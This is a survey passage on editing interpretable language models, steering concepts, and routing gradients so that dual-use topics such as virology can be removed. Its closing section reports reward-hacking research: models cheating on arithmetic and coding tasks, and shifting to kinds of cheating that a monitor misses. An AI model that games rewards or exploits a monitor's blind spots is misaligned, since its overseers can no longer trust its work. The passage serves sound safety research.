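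score(y) = Σᵢ aᵢ (vᵢ · w_y)

If none of the strengths depends on vᵢ, adding δ to vᵢ changes the score of y by exactly aᵢ(δ · w_y). An editor can therefore calculate the direct effect on every answer before making the edit. Indirect effects are harder to predict, because a language model takes its own output as input, so one changed word can alter everything after it. Also, vᵢ may not hold all of the network's information about item i, and it may hold other information too.

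### Correcting a concept bottleneck without retraining

The simplest design is the concept bottleneck. In a bottleneck for bird photographs, a concept predictor turns the picture into a list of values, such as 0.1 for "black wings". A label predictor, usually linear, then scores each species by multiplying these values by that species' weights and adding up the results. If the weight of black wings for crows is 2 and a user corrects the value from 0.1 to 1, the crow score rises by 1.8. Like the X-ray corrections, this changes the prediction for only that one picture.

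In *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) make such corrections permanent. Their method can correct wrong concept labels in the training data, remove a concept from the list, or remove training examples. In each case, they use an *influence function* to approximate the network that retraining on the corrected data would have produced.

At the end of training, the gradients of the loss on all the training examples add up to roughly zero. Taking out example m unbalances the sum by its gradient, ∇ℓ(m). The new minimum is then about one step away:

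θ_new ≈ θ + H⁻¹∇ℓ(m)

H contains the second derivatives of the total loss, so the step is longer in directions where the loss is flat. For a corrected label, ∇ℓ(m) becomes the gradient with the old label minus the gradient with the new one.

The editor applies this first to the concept predictor and then to the label predictor, whose inputs have now changed. Removing a concept would change the size of both parts, so the editor sets the concept's weights to zero during the calculation and deletes them afterwards. This works because a concept fixed at zero adds nothing to a linear sum. In a deep network, H is huge and may have no inverse, so the faster version replaces it with an approximation built from products of gradients, which can be split into much smaller matrices.

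In one test, Hu and colleagues changed one concept label in 3% of the training examples. On knee X-rays, retraining the model took 298 minutes and reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.8825, while editing it took 2.4 minutes and reached 0.8808. On bird photographs, editing took 39 seconds and retraining took 86 minutes, again with almost equal scores.

The time saved is impressive, but the matching scores are weak evidence that the edits worked. Changing so few labels hardly affects a network's overall score, so an unedited network might have matched the retrained one too. In a more convincing test, of data removal, Hu and colleagues removed 200 training photographs and measured how strongly the network's behaviour suggested that it had trained on them. The edit lowered the average score from 0.0635 to 0.0521, which closed about 80% of the gap to the score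 of 0.0495 for photographs that were never in the training set.

### Backpack language models

A short list of attributes can't support a general language model. The Backpack, an architecture from 2023, uses the vocabulary instead. Each token has 16 *sense vectors*, which are the same in every context, and a transformer decides only how much weight each of them gets:

h_t = Σⱼ Σₗ α_tjl · c(xⱼ)ₗ

Here c(xⱼ)ₗ is the l-th sense vector of the j-th token so far, and α_tjl is its weight in predicting the next token. The score of each possible next token is the dot product of h_t and that token's output vector. The senses have no preassigned meanings and specialise during ordinary training. The weights α don't depend on the sense vectors, so changing a sense vector has an exactly linear effect on h_t and the scores.

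Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, used this structure to edit a Backpack with 170 million weights. Their method, *sense fine-tuning*, learns from a single simple sentence, such as "The capital of Nauru is Yaren":

1. Score each sense vector by the weight it gets when the model predicts "Yaren", minus a multiple of its usual weight in general text.
2. Select the ten or so highest-scoring vectors out of about 800,000, and freeze the rest of the model.
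3. Train the selected vectors on the sentence, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on general text.

For Nauru, the method selected senses of the fragment "aur" and moved them towards the output vectors for the pieces of "Yaren". This raises the score of "Yaren" in proportion to the weight the model gives those senses.

The test passages were longer and more natural than the training sentences. Hewitt and colleagues limited how much editing could raise a model's loss on general text. The table gives success rates before editing and the change in percentage points under the strictest limit, a 0.001% rise in loss.

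| Task | What counts as success | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Sense fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | Capital gets at least 20% probability | 9.9% | +2.0 | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| Heads of companies | Name gets at least 5% | 3.1% | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1.6 |
| Stereotypes | Stereotyped word gets less than 0.1% | 76.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.9 |
| Pronouns for occupations | "He" and "she" within a factor of 1.5 | 9.2% | −0.5 | −0.8 | +12.0 |
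| Rare verbs | Correct form 16 times as likely as the wrong one | 56.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 | +10.6 |
| People and things newly in the news | Related name gets at least 5% | 23.0% | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| **Mean** | | **29.6%** | **+0.3** | **+0.1** | **+4.8** |

Most of the gain came from pronouns and verbs, where an edit only has to change which words go together. Facts improved much less, and even after editing, the model named only about one capital in eight correctly. When Hewitt and colleagues allowed the loss to rise by 0.1%, sense fine-tuning gained 8.6 points on average and full fine-tuning 5.7. But except under the strictest limit on the loss increase, sense fine-tuning had more side effects than the other methods on passages chosen to detect them, such as descriptions of a country's other cities.

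They then carried the edits over to GPT-J, an ordinary transformer 35 times larger, without changing its weights. At each token, they added the change in the Backpack's log-probabilities to GPT-J's own:

log p_new = log p_GPT-J + β(log p_after − log p_before) + constant

The two models must share a vocabulary, and the Backpack has to keep running alongside GPT-J. Running both the original and edited versions of the Backpack adds little computation, because they use the same weights α, which are computed only once.

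Under the strictest limit on how much the loss could rise, the edits borrowed from the small Backpack improved GPT-J by 4.1 points. Applying LoRA to GPT-J directly improved it by 1.0, and full fine-tuning did not improve it. The borrowed edits lost this advantage under looser limits. When the loss could rise by 0.1%, they gained 8.3 points and full fine-tuning gained 11.5. Editing the small Backpack therefore works better only if a developer can tolerate almost no change elsewhere.

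For correcting facts, locate-then-edit methods may work better than sense fine-tuning if the developer marks which words name the subject, as a developer usually could. Hewitt and colleagues tested one such method, MEMIT, on Pythia-6.9B, an ordinary transformer. It improved the capitals task by 2.7 points when given plain sentences and by 21.0 points when the subject was marked. Under the same limit on loss, sense fine-tuning gained 4.3 points on the Backpack, though that model is far smaller.

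On the Backpack, LoRA did worse than sense fine-tuning on all six tasks under the strictest limit, so the model isn't easier to edit with every method. Because the results don't include a transformer of the same size trained on the same text, they mainly show that an editing method benefits from a model structure built for it.

### Named concepts in Steerling-8B

Backpack senses belong to words, so no single vector stands for a topic such as tenancy law. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, has a vector for each of 33,732 named concepts. It generates text by filling in masked tokens, one block of 64 at a time. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the model and reports tests that Guide Labs ran itself.

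The named concepts need labels on the training text, and no suitable set existed. Guide Labs produced one with a system called Atlas:

1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and have a language model tag each with its topic, purpose, tone and other features.
2. Group the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discard about 17,000 incoherent ones, and have a language model name the rest.
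3. Merge near-duplicates, and train a small model to label new text with the resulting concepts.
4. Run this model on the full training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

The labels are noisy. A language model rated how relevant the predicted concepts were to passages that the labelling model hadn't trained on, and the average was 2.94 out of 5. Guide Labs showed nine people the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts. The participants recognised a concept in 55% of cases and found the words incoherent in 17%. But in a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people thought the Atlas names fitted the words better than names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). The list of concepts also reflects the topics of the training text. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and only about eight labels were designed to be relevant to alignment.

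The concept layer sits between the transformer and the output weights. It splits the transformer's final activations, h, into three parts:

h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The first part contains the named concepts, each with a vector Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. The second has the same form but contains about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The third, the *residual* ε, is what remains after subtracting the first two. Because the output step is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the individual concepts and the residual.

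Training adds three losses to the usual language-modelling loss. The first trains the named activations to match the labels. Each label applies to a whole passage, so this loss uses the probability that the concept is active on at least one masked token t, which is 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ). The second trains the unnamed part to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts. The third penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts.

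Guide Labs also randomly drops the residual during training so that the model doesn't depend on it too much. The model did noticeably worse in a trial without any residual, so Guide Labs kept it. After mid-training on another 150 billion tokens, the named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the output scores by magnitude. This figure doesn't separate named from unnamed concepts, so the share from named concepts could be much smaller.

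### Amplifying and suppressing a concept

To amplify concept c, an editor scales K_c to length 1, giving e_c, and adds γe_c to the activations at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. The strength γ is a constant divided by the largest value of e_c · w_y over all tokens y, so the largest direct boost to any token is the same for every concept. This is ordinary steering, except that the direction is one of the model's parameters, so the editor doesn't have to estimate it.

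Suppression uses a negative γ and also lowers the scores of tokens associated with the concept:

new score(y) = score(y) − s · max(0, e_c · w_y)

Without the max, subtraction would raise the scores of tokens that point away from the concept. When Guide Labs tried plain subtraction on "academic and commercial publishing", it promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints". The colour networks had a similar problem with cyan, which is at the opposite end of the axis from red.

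Guide Labs tested amplification on 72 random concepts. A language model gave each 128-token continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for the quality of the text. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
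| After pretraining, concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it produced much worse text. About a third of the less frequent concepts did not become active in the concept layer at any steering strength. Guide Labs attributes both problems to pretraining, which did not include added vectors. Giving a concept its own direction was not enough to make it reliably steerable.

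During mid-training, Guide Labs trained the model with steering applied in four short phases, using text with labels on individual tokens. It added a concept's vector at the tokens labelled with that concept. One loss trained the model to activate the concept strongly, and another trained it to put probability on the concept's characteristic words. KL-then-steer, by contrast, trains a model to keep its usual answers when a vector is added.

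In a controlled comparison, training on 10 billion tokens raised the steering score from 1.020 after pretraining to 1.088 without these rehearsals and 1.189 with them. The rehearsals barely changed results on general benchmarks. The fully mid-trained model scored 1.148, slightly lower than the model trained with rehearsals in the short test. It trained on a different mix of text, and the effect of the rehearsals may also have faded, since they came at the start of a run 15 times longer.

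Even this final score is no better than the score from prompting the pretrained model, and the comparison doesn't include a score for prompting the mid-trained model. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports an earlier test with a different setup, in which steering kept 84% of the quality of unsteered text, but it doesn't compare steering with prompting. Nguyen also demonstrates suppression on a prompt about a landlord who won't return a deposit, but the scores in both tests cover only amplification.

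### The cost of the concept layer

A fixed list of concepts takes up a smaller share of a larger model, because the concept layer grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest grows with the square of the width times the number of layers. The concept layer holds about 89% of the weights in a model with a 10-million-weight transformer, and 4% in Steerling-8B.

To measure the concept layer's effect on performance, Guide Labs trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models of many sizes, with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. With the best model size for each amount of computation C, the loss of the next-token models fell as C^−0.060 without the layer and C^−0.070 with it. For the diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. The loss fell faster with the layer, so the layer's effect on performance didn't worsen as computation increased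 over this range.

Guide Labs points out that the smallest models were unusually weak because the concept list was so large relative to the rest of the network. The steeper curves therefore don't mean that the layer would eventually make models better. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72.

Guide Labs compared its full-size model, Steerling-8B, with six models from other developers, which used different data and 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. The weakest of the six, Llama 2 7B, averaged 48.2%, and the strongest, OLMo 2 7B, averaged 67.3%. Steerling-8B is therefore usable, but because the models differ in data and computation, the comparison can't isolate how much the concept layer reduces accuracy at this size.

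### Sparse units without labels

*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) trains transformers without concept labels. In every layer except the last two, the models keep only the 64 largest activations and set the rest to zero. This constraint takes effect gradually over the first fifth of training. With so few units active at once, each tends to respond to a narrower range of tokens, and a person can name it afterwards by looking at those tokens.

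Adding a constant to a unit labeled "work" turned a fairy-tale opening into a passage about a power plant and a challenging project. Amplifying a "number" unit produced a nearly meaningless string of number words. These are single examples, without scores or a comparison with ordinary steering. Because the last two layers are ordinary transformer layers, an editor can't calculate a unit's effect on the output as a term in a sum.

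The models' accuracy seems to drop a lot, although Takahashi and colleagues call it competitive. In the largest model, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 32.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, most with four options, and from 37.5% to 27.9% on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. A developer avoids the work of labelling but loses much of the model's ability, and can't choose in advance which concepts will get their own unit.

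### Leakage

An editor can calculate the effect of a vector exactly and still be wrong about what it represents. Suppose a vector named "sports" also encodes gender. The formula still correctly predicts what happens when the editor turns it down, but the edit changes how the model treats gender as well. Researchers call this *leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines it with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A unit Ĉ for a concept C leaks information about the answer Y if

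I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Information about other concepts can leak in the same way.

Leakage occurs because units can take any value between 0 and 1, and the task loss rewards any useful information that passes through them. A unit can leak even if it predicts its own concept accurately. For example, a network could use the difference between 0.81 and 0.83 on "black wings" to signal the species. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), the unit for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the network predict "male".

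*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a network's accuracy exceeds the best that any predictor could achieve from the true concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training examples and retraining the network. The shuffled labels carry no information about the pictures, so any accuracy above chance must come from something else. A bottleneck trained without human concept labels leaked strongly in these tests, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

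When a user sets a leaky unit to its true value, accuracy can fall, because the edit overwrites extra information that the label predictor was using. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before the label predictor uses it. But such a strict bottleneck does badly if the concept list lacks something the task needs, such as "scales" for recognising reptiles.

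*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is necessary. It proposes letting the extra information through while also training the network to predict well when a user has set every concept correctly. This is a good way to support corrections, but it doesn't help with removal, because a deleted concept could survive in the extra information.

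A unit can be used to amplify a concept even if it holds only part of the information about it, but removing the concept requires a unit that holds all of it. When Hu and colleagues delete a bird attribute, correlated attributes may still reveal it, and the same would be true of the retrained network they compare against. In a Backpack, a fact can be spread across the senses of many words. Editing the senses of "aur", which is part of "Nauru", has no direct effect on a question that describes Nauru without naming it.

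In Steerling-8B, information about a concept can remain in other named concepts, in unnamed concepts and in the residual. The training penalty reduces only the linear correlation between the named part as a whole and the unnamed part as a whole. This correlation rose sharply late in pretraining, as the model relied more on its own concept predictions and less on the labels. Mid-training reduced it by 19%.

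The residual creates a more basic problem for permanent deletion. It is defined as h minus the other two parts, so the three always add up to h. If an editor deletes K_c from the weights, the residual gains whatever the named part loses, and the output doesn't change. Suppression works because it changes h or the output scores while the model runs, so it isn't permanent.

The four interpretability measures that Guide Labs tracks don't test whether a concept is confined to its own vector. A direct test would subtract a concept's contribution, hold the residual fixed, and check whether a newly trained probe can still find the concept in what remains.

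## Directing training updates into removable modules

Deleting a concept's vector from Steerling-8B doesn't remove the concept, because other parts of the model hold the same information. Gradient routing limits how far information spreads by controlling which weights learn from which text. For example, a developer who may later want to remove virology can let virology papers update only a small group of neurons, then delete those neurons after training.

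A simpler way to keep virology out of a model is *data filtering*, which leaves virology papers out of the training data. Researchers treat filtered models as the standard for removal, because fine-tuning can't uncover knowledge the model never learned. But a filtered model has one fixed set of capabilities, so a developer who wants versions with and without virology has to train twice. Filtering also works less well when some virology papers are unlabeled, because those stay in the training data.

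### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. It has four steps:

1. Label some of the data that teach the target capability. The labels can apply to whole documents or to single tokens.
2. Choose a part of the network to hold the capability, often extra neurons added for this purpose.
3. Train the network. All of it helps to predict every example, but labelled examples update only the chosen part.
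4. Ablate that part. If this harms other abilities, fine-tune briefly on ordinary data.

Routing changes only how the network learns. If a is a list of activations, the network passes on

a′ = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The mask m is 1 where an example may cause updates and 0 where it may not. Since a′ always equals a, the mask doesn't affect the prediction.

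In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights. Wherever the next token was "California", they let gradients flow through only one of the numbers that pass between the middle layers. Afterwards, adding to that number made the model write about California. The output vectors for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also pointed strongly along that number's axis, although the researchers had not restricted the gradients for those tokens.

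A larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, routed the training updates from 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of hazardous biology texts, but by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. Brief fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the damage. After further training on two of the hazardous documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the hazardous texts, compared with 0.03 on web text. Some of the removal therefore lasted, but this relearning test was very small.

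### Selective Gradient Masking

Blocking gradients at the activations has two drawbacks. A feed-forward layer computes W₂h, where h = φ(W₁x) and φ is a nonlinear function. A block at h stops the labelled text from updating W₁ but not W₂, because the gradient for W₂ is the gradient at the layer's output multiplied by hᵀ, and computing it doesn't require passing a gradient through the block. The block also cuts off gradients that earlier layers would normally receive, which disrupts their training.

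Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, solved both problems with Selective Gradient Masking. It computes every gradient as usual and then sets some of them to zero just before the update. The developer reserves some neurons and attention heads for the target topic and sorts the training data into three groups:

- *Target examples* run through the whole network but update only the reserved weights.
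- *Examples that are clearly about something else* run with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- *Unlabelled examples* run and update normally.

They tested this by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment (the strict filter).

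The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Higher values are better for biology and worse for everything else.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology knowledge and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. The weak filter removed nearly as much as masking and did far less damage, so whether masking is preferable depends on how much the small extra removal matters. The negative values arise because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on more articles about other subjects.

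In the relearning test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model until it matched an ordinary model on biology. This took 350 steps after either masking or strict filtering, and 325 after weak filtering. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone RMU, an unlearning method that corrupts a trained model's representations of a topic, needed only 50 steps.

The masked model resists relearning partly because it never learned biology well. An ordinary model could have matched its loss on biology with 85% less computation, even when the masked model kept its reserved weights. This rules out a second version, with those weights intact, for trusted biologists, though it doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to remove biology. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and let biology articles update some of the shared weights, this figure fell to 30% before the reserved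 weights were ablated and was still 88% afterwards.

### GRAM

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, aim to make both versions useful. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add several small modules to every feed-forward layer, one for each topic that a developer may want to switch off. The original layer becomes the *core*. For input h, the layer's output is

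core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

Each Eᵢ is a module, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Training alternates between two kinds of batch:

- On a *core batch* of general text, the core always runs and updates. With probability p_cr, one randomly chosen module also runs and updates, so that the model handles general text well whether modules are on or off.
- On an *auxiliary batch*, such as virology papers, the core and the virology module both run. The module always updates. The core, along with the attention layers and all other shared weights, updates only with probability p_as.

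A third setting, p_af, controls how often each topic's text appears in training.

Roland and colleagues report results as a *compute ratio*. Suppose an ordinary model trains on all the data for 10,000 steps. Its loss on virology is 3.2 after 4,000 steps and 3.0 at the end. If a GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 3.2, its compute ratio on virology is 4,000 / 10,000 = 0.4. In general,

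compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model)

where L(s) is a curve fitted to the ordinary model's loss after s steps, and L⁻¹ converts a loss back into steps. The ratio should be near 1 for general text and topics that are switched on, and as low as possible for removed topics. As the invented numbers show, a large drop in the ratio can correspond to a small rise in loss, so a ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the knowledge is gone.

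Choosing p_as and p_cr involves a tradeoff between isolation and competence. In a small model trained on children's stories, increasing p_as from 0 to 1 raised the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained story topics, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. With p_cr at 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories by itself and 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never trained on those stories. With p_cr at 1, the core depended on the modules and scored only 0.79 without them. Roland and colleagues recommend values of 0.3 to 0.5 for p_as and 0.2 to 0.5 for p_cr.

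### Removing dual-use topics from a larger model

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Four more topics each had their own module and about 40 million tokens of text: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three alternatives:

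- *Filtering* trained five separate models, one on general text only and four that each added one topic.
- *LoRA* started from a model trained only on general text, froze it, and trained a low-rank adapter for each topic.
- *MaxEnt* trained a model on everything, then unlearned topics by making its predictions on them as uncertain as possible.

For the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages (about half a million tokens) from a removed topic for up to 200 passes and kept the best result. The values are compute ratios averaged over the five sets of capabilities.

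| Method | General text | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

With its modules off, GRAM nearly matched filtering, and it needed one training run instead of five. In the relearning test, it recovered slightly more knowledge of the topics than filtering did, but far less than MaxEnt, which had mostly hidden that knowledge rather than removed it. This is more surprising because p_as was 0.5, so the core still updated on half of the auxiliary batches.

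On retained topics, GRAM's lead over filtering may not come from its modules. Its training sampled each topic's text at three or four times its natural rate, and Roland and colleagues suggest that learning all four topics together also helped.

### How GRAM compares with low-rank adapters

LoRA did as well as GRAM in this experiment, and slightly better at removal. It is also simpler, since its base model was never trained on the dual-use text. Roland and colleagues warn that their setup suits LoRA, because there was little text on each topic and training on it was brief.

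In models with 100 million weights, Roland and colleagues found that the results depended on how they trained the modules and hardly at all on which kind they used. They tested this by replacing GRAM's modules with low-rank adapters, and LoRA's adapters with small feed-forward modules.

GRAM did better than LoRA with several modules switched on at once. Turning on all four modules instead of only virology lowered GRAM's ratio from 0.985 to 0.948 on virology and from 0.960 to 0.902 on general text. The same change lowered LoRA's ratio from 0.951 to 0.780 on virology and from 0.948 to 0.761 on general text. GRAM had never trained with more than one module on, and nobody knows why its modules combine better. Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 versions of the model, and filtering would need 16 training runs to produce them.

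GRAM can also hold more than four modules. On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of separate topics from 4 to 20. General performance stayed at about 0.88 and retained topics at about 0.9, while removed topics scored between 0.65 and 0.74.

### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, increasing the training data along with the model. They kept virology and removed the other three topics. These are the ratios on the removed topics, before and after relearning:

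| Method | 50 million | 800 million | 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.665 / 1.051 | 0.491 / 0.579 | 0.419 / 0.449 |
| GRAM | 0.704 / 1.089 | 0.494 / 0.613 | 0.420 / 0.448 |
| LoRA | 0.652 / 1.024 | 0.476 / 0.566 | 0.410 / 0.437 |

All three methods removed more knowledge from larger models, relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But larger models were still better at the removed topics in absolute terms, because they learn more about everything from general text.

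The improvement in the relearning test comes partly from the test's design. The test used 512 passages for every model size, which was about 22% of the amount of text on a topic in the smallest model's training data, but only 0.2% of the amount in the largest model's. An attacker who could collect more text for a more capable model would probably recover more.

The 5-billion-weight GRAM model also scored 1.506 on virology, far above an ordinary model. Roland and colleagues consider this an artefact. In the smaller runs, gradients from general text had leaked into the modules and weakened them, and extra repetition of the dual-use text had compensated for this. At 5 billion weights, they fixed the leak but kept the repetition. They trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion weights, so it is unclear how much these results would vary between runs.

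### Absorption

GRAM had its clearest advantage when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels in experiments on models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text, so half of the virology papers trained the shared weights. GRAM instead ran and updated the core and all four modules on every unlabelled batch.

With the modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed topics, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the other two scored 0.99, so general damage to the model can't explain such a large difference. However, relearning raised GRAM's score on the removed topics to 0.76 and left the other two almost unchanged, which shrank GRAM's advantage from 0.25 to 0.09. Roland and colleagues evaluated these models only with every module off, so the results don't show how well the modules work when they are on.

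They attribute GRAM's lower score to *absorption*, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. Training on labelled virology papers first gives the virology module features that help predict such text. When the model then trains on an unlabelled virology paper, the module is already active and predicts part of the text correctly. The remaining error is smaller, so training pushes the core less strongly to learn the same features, and much of the update strengthens those already in the module.

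Shilov and colleagues found two results that fit this account. They trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After ablation, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. When they measured gradients on Spanish text without masking, the updates were much larger, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved part than elsewhere. But the other weights received updates of similar size from Spanish and English, which is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish remained after ablation.

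Nobody has tested absorption directly in GRAM, and Roland and colleagues call it a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by continuing training on the same unlabelled papers with either a specialised module or an untrained one, and comparing how much virology the core learns. In both studies, the labels were missing at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as otherwise harmless texts that contain hazardous details, and a module trained on the obvious cases may not absorb those.

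### Routing unwanted behaviour in reinforcement learning

This problem of systematic errors arises in reinforcement learning. A model receives rewards for good attempts at tasks, but it may learn to earn the reward without doing the task properly, which is called *reward hacking*. A developer can use a monitor to flag such attempts and reduce their reward. But if the monitor consistently misses some kinds of cheating, the penalty can push the model towards them.

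Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the monitor to decide where the model learns from an attempt, without changing the reward. Their method, GRAFT, works like this:

1. Freeze a pretrained model and add two sets of neurons to every feed-forward layer, a *retain adapter* and a *forget adapter*.
2. Let the model attempt tasks with both adapters on.
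3. Update both adapters on attempts that the monitor didn't flag. On flagged attempts, update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. Alongside this, train the model with only the retain adapter on, usually on similar tasks where cheating is impossible. These *anchor* updates keep the model working without the forget adapter.
5. Delete the forget adapter after training.

The doubling in step 3 makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged behaviour more slowly, so the monitor would indirectly penalise that behaviour. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the average reward for the same prompt, and GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of that average. Flagged attempts tend to earn high rewards, so including them would make honest attempts look worse than average, and the retain adapter would learn to avoid honest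 attempts.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it answered by editing short programs. The monitor caught one kind of cheating and missed others. With a reward penalty, the model stopped the detectable kind but cheated in another way on about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, it cheated on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter cut this to 1.6%, below the starting model's 4.7%, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model solved about as many puzzles but still cheated on about 22% of attempts, so the routing accounts for the lower cheating rate.

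Other methods sometimes did as well as GRAFT. One is *inoculation prompting*, which uses a special prompt during training and removes it afterwards, so that the model associates cheating with the prompt. It was less effective than GRAFT in the main experiment but matched it when cheating was possible on only half of the puzzles.

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, in six toy environments. Penalties and filtering again left high rates of undetected cheating. Models trained with GRAFT cheated least on average, but they often learned the intended task less well than models trained with penalties. Leaving out anchor updates had made no significant difference for Qwen3-8B, but for SmolLM2-135M it reduced performance on the intended task almost to zero in two of the six environments.

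The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and only a fifth of the cheating ones were labeled. On 99 new tasks, with a prompt that told the model to cheat, the GRAFT model never cheated. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest recordings both cheated about 30% of the time, and a model trained without routing cheated about 80% of the time. Without that prompt, nearly every model cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary use. It also included only one training run per method. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring an explicit instruction isn't always desirable.

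Absorption may not be what makes GRAFT work. In the puzzle experiment, the model found one profitable way to cheat and never learned the undetected ones, so there was nothing to absorb. GRAFT may instead work because the forget adapter already makes undetected cheating likely, which leaves the retain adapter little to learn from it. In exploratory runs, gradient sizes didn't clearly differ between the adapters, whereas they had for Shilov and colleagues.

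GRAFT can also fail if the model cheats on every attempt, because it then never produces honest solutions to learn from. Honest attempts update both adapters, so deleting the forget adapter can also remove some useful skill. Ward and colleagues used simple rules with deliberate blind spots as monitors. They didn't test language models as monitors, which a developer would be more likely to use.

### Labels, overlapping topics and later training

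All these methods need at least some labels before or during training, so a developer who discovers a new hazard afterwards has no module to delete. NULLs, a related method, gives each training source its own neurons, so it doesn't depend on a short list of topics.

Some capabilities may be impossible for any method to separate cleanly, as Anthropic acknowledges in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the GRAM research. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 on Lisp but 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. LoRA's ratios were similar, at 0.10, 0.60 and 0.72, even though its frozen base model had never trained on the texts for those topics. General web text, code and science papers evidently teach a lot of cybersecurity, and removing more of it would also remove useful knowledge.

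The GRAM experiments also measured only how well models predict text. A model with a ratio of 0.5 on virology might be useless to someone planning an attack, or it might still provide the few facts that person needs. Developers would need to test this directly before deciding who may use each version.

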